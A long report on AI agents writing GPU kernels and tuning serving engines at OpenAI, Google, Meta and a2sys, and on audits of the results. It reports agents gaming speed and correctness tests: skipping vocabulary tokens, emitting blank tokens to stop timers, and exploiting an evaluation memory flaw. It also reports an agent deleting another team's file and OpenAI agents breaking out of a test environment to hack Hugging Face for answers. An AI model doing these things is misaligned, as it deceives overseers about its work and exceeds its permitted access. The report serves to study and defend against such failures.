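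Splitting every request into the same number of chunks wastes time when the requests differ greatly in length. As a simplified example, suppose a GPU with 64 cores must read the caches of eight requests, one with 100,000 tokens and seven with 1,000 each. If the engine splits every request into eight chunks, each core gets one chunk. The long request's chunks contain 12,500 tokens each and the short requests' chunks contain 125, so most cores finish almost at once and then wait. If the engine instead splits the long request into 57 chunks and leaves the short ones whole, the largest chunk has about 1,750 tokens, and reading the caches takes about a seventh of the time. The whole step speeds up by less, because other operations take as long as before.

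The April figure measures speed, and the July figure measures cost. Generating tokens 20% faster lowers the cost of each token by at most 17%, while cutting costs by 20% yields 25% more output for the same money. OpenAI doesn't state whether the July saving is relative to a system that already included the April change. It also didn't publish a comparison with engineers working without the model for either figure.

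According to the April announcement, Codex sketched approaches, set up experiments and helped the team decide which optimisations deserved more effort. OpenAI reports that it met its goal of serving GPT-5.5 with the same delay per token as GPT-5.4, a less capable model. The agents' code was only one reason for this, because the company had also designed GPT-5.5 for the NVIDIA systems that serve it.

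### One unaided success in four on serving code

In November, OpenAI published a less flattering measurement in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated how often its agents, without human intervention, complete tasks that its researchers give them.

| Task | Period | Estimated unaided success |
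|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | March, then October | 23%, then 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | March, then October | 13%, then 35% |

The November estimate of a 25% success rate on serving code is compatible with the July post, which reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote production kernels by itself. The post describes changes that worked, while the estimate also covers tasks on which the agent failed or needed help. Older models don't explain the difference, because the measurement began three days after the July post.

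An optimisation project can succeed even if most attempts fail, as long as tests catch the failures. In one 24-hour run by Lee and colleagues at a2sys, agents produced 17 changes that were ready for a full speed test. Only six were kept, but the server's throughput rose by more than a third. A good kernel saves money on every request, which can outweigh the computing time, and perhaps the engineer's attention, that failed attempts take up.

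The 25% also leaves out tasks that the agent completed with some help. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's September figures show that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. OpenAI may therefore get useful serving code from considerably more than a quarter of its tasks, though neither account gives that share.

The category is also broader than kernels. Writing serving code can mean adding a feature or changing how several parts of the engine work together. But the best agents passed 75% of such tasks in SWE-Serve, three times OpenAI's rate. Those tasks had clear descriptions and existing human solutions. OpenAI's researchers may hand over vaguer or harder problems, and they judge success differently, so the gap doesn't show that the benchmark overstates ability by a factor of three.

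The rise since March is harder to interpret than the rate. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement. Researchers OpenAI interviewed also criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop".

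OpenAI benefits directly from lower serving costs because its own researchers use agents heavily. On an average day in October, each researcher's agents ran for a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays. The median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, though OpenAI's own costs are lower if it earns a margin on its service. If these agents run on the same serving stack as customers' requests, a 20% saving would let OpenAI do more research with the same GPUs.

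OpenAI's posts don't describe who approves an agent's change before it reaches customers. But in Anthropic's account of its own work, as The Rundown AI summarises it, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's data centres

Google was using code from a language-model agent in its data centres well before OpenAI's reports. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which two Gemini models propose changes to a program, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce better ones. Automatic tests run and score each version, and the system stores the results in a database. An evolutionary algorithm then selects which earlier programs to give the models in the next round. The method suits problems where a program can measure success, including the design of kernels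 and schedulers.

| Target | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | 0.7% of worldwide computing capacity recovered |
| Matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% |
| FlashAttention kernel on GPUs | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU, Google's AI chip | Unnecessary bits removed, no speed figure |

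The scheduling rule had been in production for more than a year by May 2025. Its 0.7% saving is smaller than the kernel speedups but applies to Google's whole fleet of machines. The agent wrote the rule as a short piece of readable code, which Google's engineers found easier to predict and debug than a less transparent method.

The Gemini result illustrates Amdahl's law. Making a kernel 1.23 times as fast cut total training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel originally took about 5% of that time. At the scale of Gemini's training, 1% was still a worthwhile saving. The change sped up training rather than serving, and it benefited the same kind of model that had helped to produce it.

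A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a job that had taken people months. It also made Spanner, Google's distributed database, write 20% less extra data to storage for each request. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, used it to speed up training and inference of its molecular models about fourfold.

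These results show that agents can improve infrastructure that experts have already tuned. The results are weaker evidence about serving language models, because neither post gives a figure for the cost or speed of serving Gemini.

### Missing kernels at Meta

Meta uses agents to write kernels for the recommendation models that choose which advertisements people see. These models estimate how likely a person is to respond to an item. According to *KernelEvolve* (2025), more than 1,500 such models make hundreds of trillions of predictions a day on NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and Meta's own MTIA chips.

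Each chip needs its own version of every kernel, and an expert takes two to eight weeks to optimise one for a new platform. A new hardware generation arrives every 12 to 18 months and can make the old versions obsolete. KernelEvolve takes a description of an operation and searches for a fast implementation by testing and profiling candidates. Language models' training data contains no code for private chips such as MTIA, so the system looks up the chip's rules in a knowledge base and adds them to the prompt. Meta reports that KernelEvolve reduced development time from weeks to hours.

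Meta often needs a kernel that doesn't exist yet. A recommendation model first has to transform its raw data, for instance by sorting values into ranges, and Meta's models use more than 200 such operations. These involve little arithmetic, but if the chip has no kernel for even one of them, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate CPU servers and send it over the network. *KernelEvolve* compares two arrangements for one production model. When the client prepared the data and called the MTIA servers directly, 99% of requests finished within 61 milliseconds. With a separate CPU tier in between, the figure was 97 milliseconds, just under the limit of 100.

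A missing kernel can therefore be a bigger problem than a slow one, so an agent that writes the missing kernel is useful even if its code is only reasonably fast. The same applies to a new language model on an unusual chip, where the agents in RSIBench-Infra and VibeServe also found the most room for improvement.

Kernels written by Meta's KernelEvolve ran up to 17 times as fast as PyTorch in production uses. That figure is the best case for a kernel, not a gain for the whole service, and PyTorch is an easy baseline. The system also solved all 250 KernelBench problems it attempted and wrote correct versions of 160 standard PyTorch operations for each of three hardware platforms. Meta has made agent-written kernels part of a large live service, but for recommendation models rather than language models.

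### Most of a day spent testing

a2sys sells tokens from open-weight models that it runs on its own GPUs. Engines such as vLLM usually support a new model on the day of its release, so a provider can offer it at once. Making it efficient can take months, and by then a better model may be out. Lee and colleagues therefore ask how quickly agents can bring a new deployment to a competitive level of throughput on real hardware.

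They first ran the ordinary cycle for 24 hours, using GLM-5.3-Flash on a server with eight H100s. In this cycle, every change gets a full speed test on the GPUs. A lead agent directed up to eight coding agents and diagnosed the system again after each round of changes.

Speed tests occupied the server for 18.8 of the 24 hours, including 8.0 hours spent starting and warming up the engine. The 11 changes the agents discarded took up 11.3 hours of server time, because a bad change takes about as long to test as a good one.

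Meanwhile, the eight slots for coding agents were idle 89% of the time, with 449 idle minutes for every 36 minutes spent writing code and 21 spent checking it. Agents took between 6 and 231 minutes to write a kernel change. Those that finished early waited for the rest, and then all of them waited for the speed tests, so adding agents would only have lengthened the queue for those tests.

Letting each agent start a new task as soon as its last one had been tested didn't help either. The lead agent needs a fresh diagnosis to choose each new task, and the diagnosis uses the same GPUs. With this change, the system took 14.8 hours to reach a throughput that the original arrangement reached in 12.8.

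### A simulator in place of most GPU tests

A2Optimizer, the system that Lee and colleagues built to remove this bottleneck, tests most changes in a simulator called A2Sim. The simulator runs on ordinary CPUs and predicts how fast the server would be without running the model. It has three main parts:

- a database of measured running times for each kernel at many batch sizes and context lengths;
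- a list of the kernels that the language model runs at each step;
- a copy of vLLM's rules for scheduling requests and managing the cache.

A2Sim replays a recorded workload. At each step, it applies vLLM's rules to decide which requests to process, looks up the running times of the necessary kernels, and advances its clock by the total. It then removes finished requests and adds new ones, as the real engine would.

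If an agent fuses two kernels that take 30 and 20 microseconds per layer into one that takes 35, a model with 60 layers saves 0.9 milliseconds per step. Requests then finish earlier, which changes the make-up of later batches, so the effect on the service isn't simply proportional to the saving. Replaying the workload in the simulator captures these effects. A test at five load levels takes about four minutes there, compared with 1.3 hours on the GPU server, and an operator can run many simulations at once.

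The lead agent also uses the simulator for diagnosis. It estimates the most that speeding up each kernel could save by multiplying the kernel's share of the step time by the fraction of its running time above the hardware limit. A kernel that takes 40% of a step but could run only 5% faster offers a gain of about 2%, while one that takes 20% and could run in half the time offers 10%, so the agent should start with the second. The simulator also records how full the cache is and how often the engine evicts requests, which can reveal a shortage of memory.

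Before the agents write any code, A2Optimizer uses the simulator to choose the starting configuration. It varies one setting at a time and keeps the values that help, then tries every combination of those values and the defaults. For example, if drafting 2 or 4 tokens is better than the default of 1, and batch limits of 128 or 256 are better than the default of 64, it tests all nine combinations. The method is fast, but it can miss a setting that helps only in combination with another.

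### Keeping the simulator accurate

Earlier simulators modelled a fixed engine, so an agent that rewrites the engine would soon make their predictions wrong. In A2Optimizer, each coding agent has to deliver a simulator update along with its change.

If the agent has made an existing kernel faster, it measures the new kernel on a GPU and adds the times to the database. If it has fused several kernels, it also edits the list of kernels in each step. A change to the engine's scheduling or cache rules takes more work, because a separate agent must write the same rule in the simulator. A2Optimizer then runs the modified engine code and the simulator on the same workload and compares their decisions at every step, including which requests they batch or evict and which cache blocks they reuse. The simulator can use the new rule only if every decision matches. This comparison runs on CPUs, so it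 doesn't add to the queue for GPUs.

A2Optimizer accepts a change if the simulator predicts that throughput or speed per user will improve by more than 0.5% at some level of load, and that neither will fall by more than 0.5% at any level. If a change helps at one load and hurts at another, the lead agent decides, giving most weight to the load that the operator expects. Tests of whether each change produces correct output still run on GPUs.

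After about eight accepted changes, A2Optimizer measures the whole server on the GPUs. It traces any difference from the prediction to particular kernels and corrects their times. Throughput predictions were off by an average of 6.0% with a check every four changes and 7.3% with one every 16.

The simulator's error of 6–7% is much larger than the 0.5% improvements it has to judge, but it compares two versions of the same server, so any error that affects both equally cancels out. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the simulator would have rejected a change that helps on real GPUs. The periodic GPU test measures the accepted changes only as a group, so a slightly harmful one could stay in the server unnoticed. Either mistake can make the result worse, but neither can inflate the reported speedups, which were all measured on GPUs.

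A2Sim doesn't model delays on the host processor, such as the time needed to launch kernels or schedule requests, so A2Optimizer tests each change that targets these delays on the GPUs. In one run, it accepted four of the six changes it tested this way. Those four produced 42% of the total gain in throughput, so a simulator alone would have missed much of the improvement. When A2Optimizer diagnosed the real server less often, after every 16 changes, it tested only three such changes and accepted none.

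### How much time the simulator saved

Lee and colleagues compared A2Optimizer with the ordinary GPU-based method on four models, giving each method 24 hours. For each model, they recorded how long each method took to reach the ordinary method's highest throughput.

| Model | Workload | Hours with GPU tests only | Hours with A2Optimizer | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Coding agents | 12.8 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
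| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Coding agents | 23.3 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Coding agents | about 23 | 1.5 | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Chat | 23.8 | 21.2 | 1.1 |

The geometric mean is 3.9, but it falls to about 2.5 without the Qwen model. On Qwen, the ordinary method improved throughput by only 5%, and the configuration that A2Optimizer chose before writing any code was already better than that. On GPT-OSS-120B, A2Optimizer came within 1% of the target after 12.5 hours but passed it only after 21.2 hours.

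The advantage is smaller in the final results. After 24 hours, A2Optimizer's servers had 6–11% more throughput than the ordinary method's, and each user received tokens 4–38% faster. On GLM-5.3-Flash, A2Optimizer accepted 41 changes and the ordinary method accepted six, so most of the extra changes must have added very little. The simulator mainly saves time, which matters most to operators who have to repeat the work every few weeks.

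A2Optimizer raised throughput by 12–52% over the untuned servers at a load of 32 simultaneous requests. GLM-5.3-Flash gained the most, going from 82 to 125 output tokens per second per GPU. If a GPU rents for $1.99 an hour, as Yeon and colleagues assume, the GPU cost of a million output tokens would fall from about $6.75 to $4.43. At 64 requests, which overloaded the untuned server, throughput rose fivefold, from 29 to 144 tokens per second per GPU. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge changed by at most 0.23 percentage points.

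The exact time savings are uncertain because they seem to vary from run to run. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the system reached a set target in 13.3 hours with two coding agents, 19.9 with four and 11.3 with eight. There is no obvious reason for four agents to be slower than two, so chance probably played a part. The evidence that GPU testing was the bottleneck is stronger. A2Optimizer used about a quarter of an hour of server time per change, compared with 1.2 hours for the ordinary method. Letting agents start new tasks without waiting for one another helped only with the simulator, where A2Optimizer reached its target 2.1 times as quickly.

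The comparison also leaves out the effort of building A2Sim. A large operator may already have a simulator for planning its hardware, and Lee and colleagues suggest connecting the agents to it instead. A small operator with one model might do better with the slower GPU tests.

### From the test server to customers

a2sys uses A2Optimizer for its own service. When a new open-weight model comes out, the company offers it the same day with default settings. Agents then tune a separate copy on a small pool of GPUs, while most of the fleet serves customers. When the agents have finished, A2Optimizer passes the new settings and code to the deployment system, which installs them on the live servers. The agents therefore never experiment on a server that customers are using. Lee and colleagues measured all their published gains on a test server with public workloads, however, and give no figures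 from the live service.

The company's privacy policy limits what its agents can learn from real traffic. a2sys doesn't store prompts or answers, only data such as the arrival time and length of each request. This is enough to reproduce the load on the server, but some of the best optimisations, such as the speculative decoding in ServerBench, depend on the text itself. Operators with a similar policy have to test these optimisations on public recordings, but their own customers may write very different prompts.

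## Audits of what the agents delivered

a2sys found that its faster servers scored almost the same as before on mathematics and general knowledge. Any faster server should pass such a test, but several agent-built engines have kept a good score while losing something else. When Xu and colleagues audited the 24 final engines from SEIS, they found problems in 13. These engines either skipped part of the model's computation or scored more than three percentage points below the original on at least one of two tasks. All 13 had passed the tests that decided which engines to keep.

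### Why a faster engine gives slightly different answers

GPUs store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. A kernel may add thousands of numbers, and a faster kernel usually adds them in a different order because it divides the sum among parallel threads. The differences are normally tiny, but the old and new results rarely match bit for bit. Li (2025) notes that results may change even when the same code runs on a different type of GPU.

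When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can make the engines pick different ones, and the answers diverge from there. Xu and colleagues compared their best engine with the original at 464 positions during speculative decoding, and the two chose the same token at 98.7% of them. Answers to their maths questions averaged 175 tokens. If the mismatches were independent, only about one in ten answers of that length would be identical. The best engine's answers were no worse on average than the original's.

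A correctness test therefore has to allow some difference. One common measure is the KL divergence between the two engines' next-token probabilities:

KL = Σ *p*(token) × ln(*p*(token) ÷ *q*(token)),

where *p* is the original engine's probability and *q* is the faster engine's. SEIS allowed an average KL of 0.05. It also allowed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, to rise by 5%, and it required the engines to choose the same token at 88% of positions or more.

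An agent rewarded for speed has a reason to use up this allowance, either with 8-bit weights, which are ordinary engineering, or by leaving work out. Suppose an engine skips the computation for a large group of rare tokens with a combined probability of 0.1%, and assigns them 0.0001% instead. The KL is then about 0.006, roughly an eighth of the SEIS limit, even though the engine almost never produces those tokens.

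### What the usual checks miss

| Check | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | A kernel's output with a reference, within a tolerance | Input sizes and extreme values outside the test |
| Perplexity and KL | Probabilities on a fixed text | Rare tokens, and code that runs only in other modes |
| Token agreement | The most likely next token at each position | Changes to all the less likely tokens |
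| Task accuracy | Scores on a set of questions | Other abilities, and losses too small for the sample |
| Code inspection | The new code with the original | Bugs that the reviewer overlooks |

Testing accuracy only on similar tasks can miss large losses on other kinds of task. One of Claude Opus 5's engines in SEIS scored 0.9 points above the original on maths but 28.9 points below it at finding a fact in a long text. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's engines lost only 2.4 points on maths but 29.6 on the long texts.

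Small samples also make real losses hard to detect. The best SEIS engine's gain of 1.06 points on 660 maths questions has a 90% confidence interval from −0.92 to +3.04, so even 660 questions were too few to establish that the two engines were within three points of each other. Zhong and colleagues used only 20 questions in ServerBench and let a server get two fewer right than the original model, a test that can catch a badly damaged model but few smaller losses.

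The accuracy test in *InferenceBench* was larger, with 500 ten-option questions, but the original model answered only 128 correctly, and guessing would get about 50. A faster server could answer six fewer correctly and still pass at a threshold of 95% of the original accuracy. The same 117 runs passed both the quality and cheating checks whether the threshold was 60% or 95%, so the accuracy test mostly separated working servers from badly broken ones.

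### Four failures in SEIS

Xu and colleagues describe four cases in which an engine had a serious fault but passed the tests in use at the time. Some of these cases come from early trials, and the researchers improved the tests as they went.

In the first case, the test used multiple-choice questions and scored the model's probabilities for the options. An engine can compute those probabilities in a single prefill pass, so the test never ran the decode code that the agent had changed. An early engine matched the original on every question but did worse at writing out answers to maths problems. Xu and colleagues switched to tasks with written answers. Their numerical tests still covered only ordinary decoding, so they had to check the best engine's speculative decoding separately.

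The second fault concerned the token that ends an answer. The speed test ignored this token and forced every answer to a fixed length. One engine removed the token from its output layer and, on maths questions, always kept generating text until it reached the length limit. Another engine passed the speed test but crashed when answers were allowed to end normally. Xu and colleagues added a test of four short prompts whose answers had to end on their own, and it rejected 14 of the 480 sessions in the main experiment.

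A third engine saved time by storing information that its attention kernels needed and reusing it at later steps, sometimes after a new request had made that information invalid. The engine worked when the test repeated one prompt, but it could hang on a series of different requests. Xu and colleagues added varied requests to the speed test that agents could run themselves. In a later run, an agent hit the same hang and fixed it without help.

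The fourth case was the hardest to detect. At each step, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, about 152,000 tokens for Qwen3. One GPT-5.6 Sol engine skipped this computation for 59,872 tokens, or 39%, and used fixed values instead. Its maths test score fell by only 1.36 points, because English questions with numerical answers use a small part of the vocabulary. Speed tests on hidden workloads didn't expose the problem either, since the engine was 2.37 times as fast as the original on those and 2.43 times as fast on the visible workloads. Xu and colleagues found the skipped tokens by reading the code.

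This shortcut helps a small model more than a much larger one, because the output layer is usually a larger share of a small model's weights. In Qwen3-0.6B it holds about a quarter of them, so skipping 39% of the layer avoids roughly a tenth of the weight reading if all weights are stored at the same precision.

Nine of GPT-5.6 Sol's 12 final engines left out part of the vocabulary, and a tenth skipped one layer's attention at certain context lengths. The audit found no such omissions in Opus 5's engines, including the fastest one. Some chains shared code, so the nine cases were not all independent. For example, of the three engines whose chains exchanged work every nine sessions, two left out exactly 49,152 tokens each and the third left out at least that many.

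Five of GPT-5.6 Sol's engines also ran differently depending on whether an answer could end early. When the length is fixed, as in the speed test, an engine can run several decode steps together without checking for an end token. Real users would benefit less from this mode.

Five of the 13 problem engines had already failed a maths check during the experiment. The next agent in a chain could see this result, but a failure didn't stop it from inheriting the engine.

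### Stalls, crashes and uninitialised memory in ServerBench

The faults in ServerBench mostly came from interactions between requests. Qwen3.8-Max changed its server's rule for admitting requests so that long prompts wouldn't slow down answers already in progress. It then tested the change with a short prompt and a replay that completed 11 requests. But the new rule also permanently blocked prompts in a certain length range, even when the server had no other requests. In the final test, the server stalled on a 315,000-token prompt.

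Kimi K3 encountered a numerical error and a crash in its prefix cache during a replay. It fixed the numerical error and tested one long prompt on a freshly started engine, and the test passed. The cache could store a prefix but crashed when the same prefix arrived again, which a single prompt couldn't reveal. The crash recurred in the final evaluation and made the server useless for coding sessions, which constantly reuse prefixes.

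Claude Opus 5.5 found a similar problem before submitting its Gemma server. It had added a way to interrupt a request, move the request's cached data out of GPU memory and restore it later. To force the server to use this code, the agent made the cache much smaller. It then compared the resumed answers with those from uninterrupted runs and found that some of the resumed answers were wrong.

The fault was older than the new feature. The server was reading parts of the cache that it had reserved but never written, and such memory can contain any bit pattern, including NaN ("not a number"). Multiplying NaN by zero still gives NaN, so an unused entry can corrupt a result even when attention gives it zero weight. The agent made the server clear the cache at the start and ignore invalid entries. Zhong and colleagues later repeated the same kind of stress test, and the server passed all three runs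 with the repair and failed all three without it.

The agent checked that its final server's answers ended normally under load or with long prompts in only 5 of the 33 runs. In 8 of the 11 runs that failed verification, a related symptom had appeared before submission. The agents in those runs had usually noticed a problem but dismissed it, fixed it incompletely or reintroduced it with a later edit.

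### The AI CUDA Engineer and tests of single kernels

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, provided an early public example of a false speedup. In February 2025, it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write GPU kernels, and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. Outside users soon reran a kernel with a claimed speedup of about 150 times and found it roughly three times slower than PyTorch. The kernel had apparently passed the correctness test because the memory where the test looked for its output still contained the reference implementation's answer.

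Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company tightened the tests and began revising its paper. An evolutionary search can find such a flaw without intent to cheat, because it keeps whatever scores highest, and a kernel that does almost no work is very fast.

Kernel tests can also miss plain mistakes. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) explains that KernelBench and similar benchmarks fix the input size, number format and tolerance for each kernel. Sarkar retested 15 correct kernels and nine with errors typical of language models on many generated inputs. In an accompanying demonstration, Sarkar reproduced three types of bug that pass the usual check but show up in a comparison with a 64-bit reference on varied inputs. Sarkar planted the bugs, so the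 experiment can't show how common they are in kernels that agents write.

### Mistake or gaming?

Auditors often cannot tell from the code whether an agent meant to mislead anyone. They can more easily check whether the fault raised the measured score and whether the instructions prohibited it.

The ServerBench faults look like honest errors, because a server that stalls or crashes gets no score and Opus 5.5 tried to find the bug in its own server. The blank first tokens in InferenceBench look like deliberate gaming, because the only use of a blank token is to stop the timer early.

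The missing vocabulary in SEIS is harder to classify. Xu and colleagues call it reward hacking, and it did raise the score by removing work. But the only explicit prohibition they describe is on changing the test scripts, and an operator whose users all write in one language might want a smaller vocabulary. The ServerBench instructions were much stricter and banned truncation, approximate computation and reduced precision, so an agent that left out tokens there would clearly have broken the rules.

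Weak tests made both kinds of fault possible. A test with varied requests catches a stale cache whether the agent overlooked the problem or knowingly ignored it. The agent's intent matters more when the operator decides how to respond. A better test is usually enough to deal with an honest error, but an agent that games one test may try to game the next one too.

Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. Its test of cheating in ordinary agent tasks covers 20 models, with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). The Ukrainian news site InternetUA lists results for most of the models below in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато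 менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. The test defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using. That is a serious failure, but it differs from faking a speedup, so the cheating rates can't predict how often these models would cheat when tuning a server.

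Even a low rate of cheating matters in a long project. If an agent cheated in 4.1% of sessions, independently each time, a chain of 20 sessions would have a 57% chance of containing at least one case. At 0.8%, the chance would be 15%. Since each session inherits the code from the last, one undetected shortcut can remain in every later version.

### Separate evaluators and hidden workloads

The simplest protection is to keep the scoring program where the agent can't change it. Xu and colleagues restored the test files before scoring each engine and ran the scoring outside the agent's process. These steps prevent an agent from changing its own score, but they couldn't prevent the missing vocabulary, because that engine passed the unaltered tests.

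The agent also must not have access to the answers. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face to look for answers to a cybersecurity test.

Ding and colleagues limited each kernel task in Φ-Bench to one submission because an agent with repeated attempts might keep results from an earlier run and make the kernel appear faster without improving it.

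Hidden workloads catch a different set of faults. They showed that one SEIS engine became slower than the original on longer inputs, and a third of the servers in ServerBench failed the final tests. A hidden workload can reveal a fault only if it differs from the visible workloads in a way that triggers the fault. The hidden tests in SEIS used new prompt and answer lengths but the same three kinds of text, so they couldn't reveal which tokens an engine had dropped.

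ServerBench also checks whether the text comes from the right model. A server could otherwise save time by padding its fixed-length answers with invented tokens. Zhong and colleagues take up to 16 suspicious passages and have the original model score them. They tolerate a gap of up to 4.0 in log-probability per token, a factor of about 55 in probability. The check should catch obviously fabricated text but would miss many smaller changes in quality.

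### Judge agents

Having a language model read an agent's code and records can cost less than having a person do it. InferenceBench used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its judge, then had GPT-5.4 repeat the judging. The two models' verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. They disagreed mostly about decoding runs, where aggressive speculative decoding can be hard to distinguish from cheating.

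The judge missed one violation in the 50 runs that people checked. Most of those runs were honest, so the judge's miss rate among actual violations was higher than 1 in 50. It was at least 1 in 12, even if the sample included all 11 runs that the judge flagged.

Other reviewers have also had trouble measuring how much cheating they miss. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its review tool found in older agent tests, but it warns that the tool may have missed others. In Φ-Bench, automatic rules flagged three requests, all from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the judge decided that none was cheating. Ding and colleagues attribute the lack of confirmed cheating to their safeguards, which included telling the models what counted as cheating. They don't report how often their judge misses violations, so this result is only moderate evidence that the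 models didn't cheat.

Zhong and colleagues combine a judge agent with human inspection. Reviewers can reject a server that passed every automatic test, or overturn a failure if they find the code follows the rules. Only code review found the missing vocabulary in SEIS, but it takes expert time and becomes harder as agents produce more code.

### FpSan: comparing kernels without a tolerance

FpSan, part of the Triton compiler, is one of the tools OpenAI uses to check GPT-5.6 Sol's kernels. It avoids rounding problems by replacing floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic during the test.

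Triton's *Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan)* describes the procedure:

1. Convert each floating-point number to an integer with a fixed, reversible rule. For 32-bit numbers, the result lies between 0 and 2³² − 1.
2. Do the kernel's additions and multiplications on these integers, wrapping around at 2³² as a clock does at 12.
3. Convert the results back, so that the rest of the program can continue.

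The order of additions makes no difference in this arithmetic. For example, suppose numbers wrap around at 16 and a kernel has to add 9, 12 and 5. Starting with 9 + 12 gives 21, which wraps to 5, and adding 5 gives 10. Starting with 12 + 5 gives 17, which wraps to 1, and adding 9 also gives 10. A kernel that leaves out the last number and adds only 9 and 12 gets 5 instead.

FpSan's outputs are meaningless as ordinary numbers, so an engineer runs both the old and the new kernel under it and compares the results. If the two kernels carry out the same algebra, the results must match exactly, so the check allows no margin of error that an agent could exploit. A kernel that skipped part of the vocabulary would almost certainly fail if the comparison covered the whole output.

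Attention also needs exponentials, which FpSan replaces with powers of a fixed integer. This preserves the rule that exp(*x* + *y*) = exp(*x*) × exp(*y*). According to cp4space's *Schanuel’s conjecture and the semantics of FPSan*, written by one of the tool's developers, the guarantee covers matrix multiplication and most of self-attention. It applies to programs whose sequence of steps doesn't depend on the numbers they process, and the proof relies on Schanuel's conjecture, an unsolved problem in number theory.

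Within these limits, equivalent kernels always match, so a mismatch means that the kernels compute different things. Because the test covers only some inputs, a match is strong evidence that they are equivalent but not proof.

FpSan deliberately ignores rounding, infinities and NaN. It also treats conversion between the two common 16-bit formats as lossless, although one overflows at a much smaller number. Finding an overflow like the one in Qu and colleagues' fast kernel therefore still requires an ordinary test with extreme values. FpSan also can't find a bad admission rule or a stale cache elsewhere in the engine. OpenAI does not say how many faulty kernels the tool has caught.

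### Memory checkers and formal proofs

Zeng and colleagues found that some agent-written kernels read past the end of their input. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed Triton-Sanitizer to find such errors, which FpSan isn't designed to catch. Older tools are slow because they check every memory instruction in the compiled program, and they give little information about where the mistake is in the source code. Triton-Sanitizer works on Triton kernels for different makes of GPU. FpSan and Triton-Sanitizer together cover wrong formulas and wrong memory accesses, but neither can establish that a whole server works.

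Formal verification goes further by proving that a program has a property for every permitted input. Researchers have proved optimised CPU code correct this way. GPU code is harder to verify because huge numbers of threads run at once and must wait for one another at the right moments. The mathematical proof behind FpSan covers the testing method and doesn't show that any particular kernel is correct.

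Neither SEIS nor ServerBench includes a formal proof that an agent-built engine behaves like the original. Such a proof would need a definition of "the same behaviour" for two engines that round numbers differently. The definition would also have to cover properties that no kernel controls, such as whether every permitted prompt eventually gets an answer.

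## Models of how far the feedback loop can go

Suppose a company's tests catch the faulty changes, so it installs only real improvements. A 20% cut in serving costs, like OpenAI's, then gives it 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many tokens per dollar. If the company uses some of the extra tokens to run agents that find further savings, those savings pay for more searching.

Let ρ be the further gain, in percent, that each 1% gain leads to. A first gain of 1% brings another ρ%, which brings another ρ²%, and so on. The total, in percent, is

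1 + ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.3, the total is 1.43%. At ρ = 1 or more, each round's gain is at least as large as the one before, so the total grows without limit. The last column of the table compounds the gains because adding them is inaccurate for a gain as large as 25%.

| ρ | Total from a first gain of 1% | Tokens per dollar after a first gain of 25% (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|
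| 0 | 1% | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.11% | 1.28 |
| 0.3 | 1.43% | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9.3 |

The loop adds little unless ρ is fairly close to 1. The server benchmarks can't be used to estimate ρ, because the agents in them didn't run on the servers they improved. OpenAI uses the phrase "a continuous feedback loop" for the cycle of measuring, changing and checking in its inference work, which would exist even if the agents ran on somebody else's GPUs. The company is optimistic that optimisation will speed up. Estimating ρ would require knowing how much of any gain came from computing power that an earlier gain had freed, which OpenAI hasn't published.

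### A growth model

A constant ρ is a crude assumption, since engineers usually find the easy improvements first. Economists have a standard model of research that allows for this. Let *S* be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do, and let *E* be research effort. Then

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *E*^λ × *S*^(−β).

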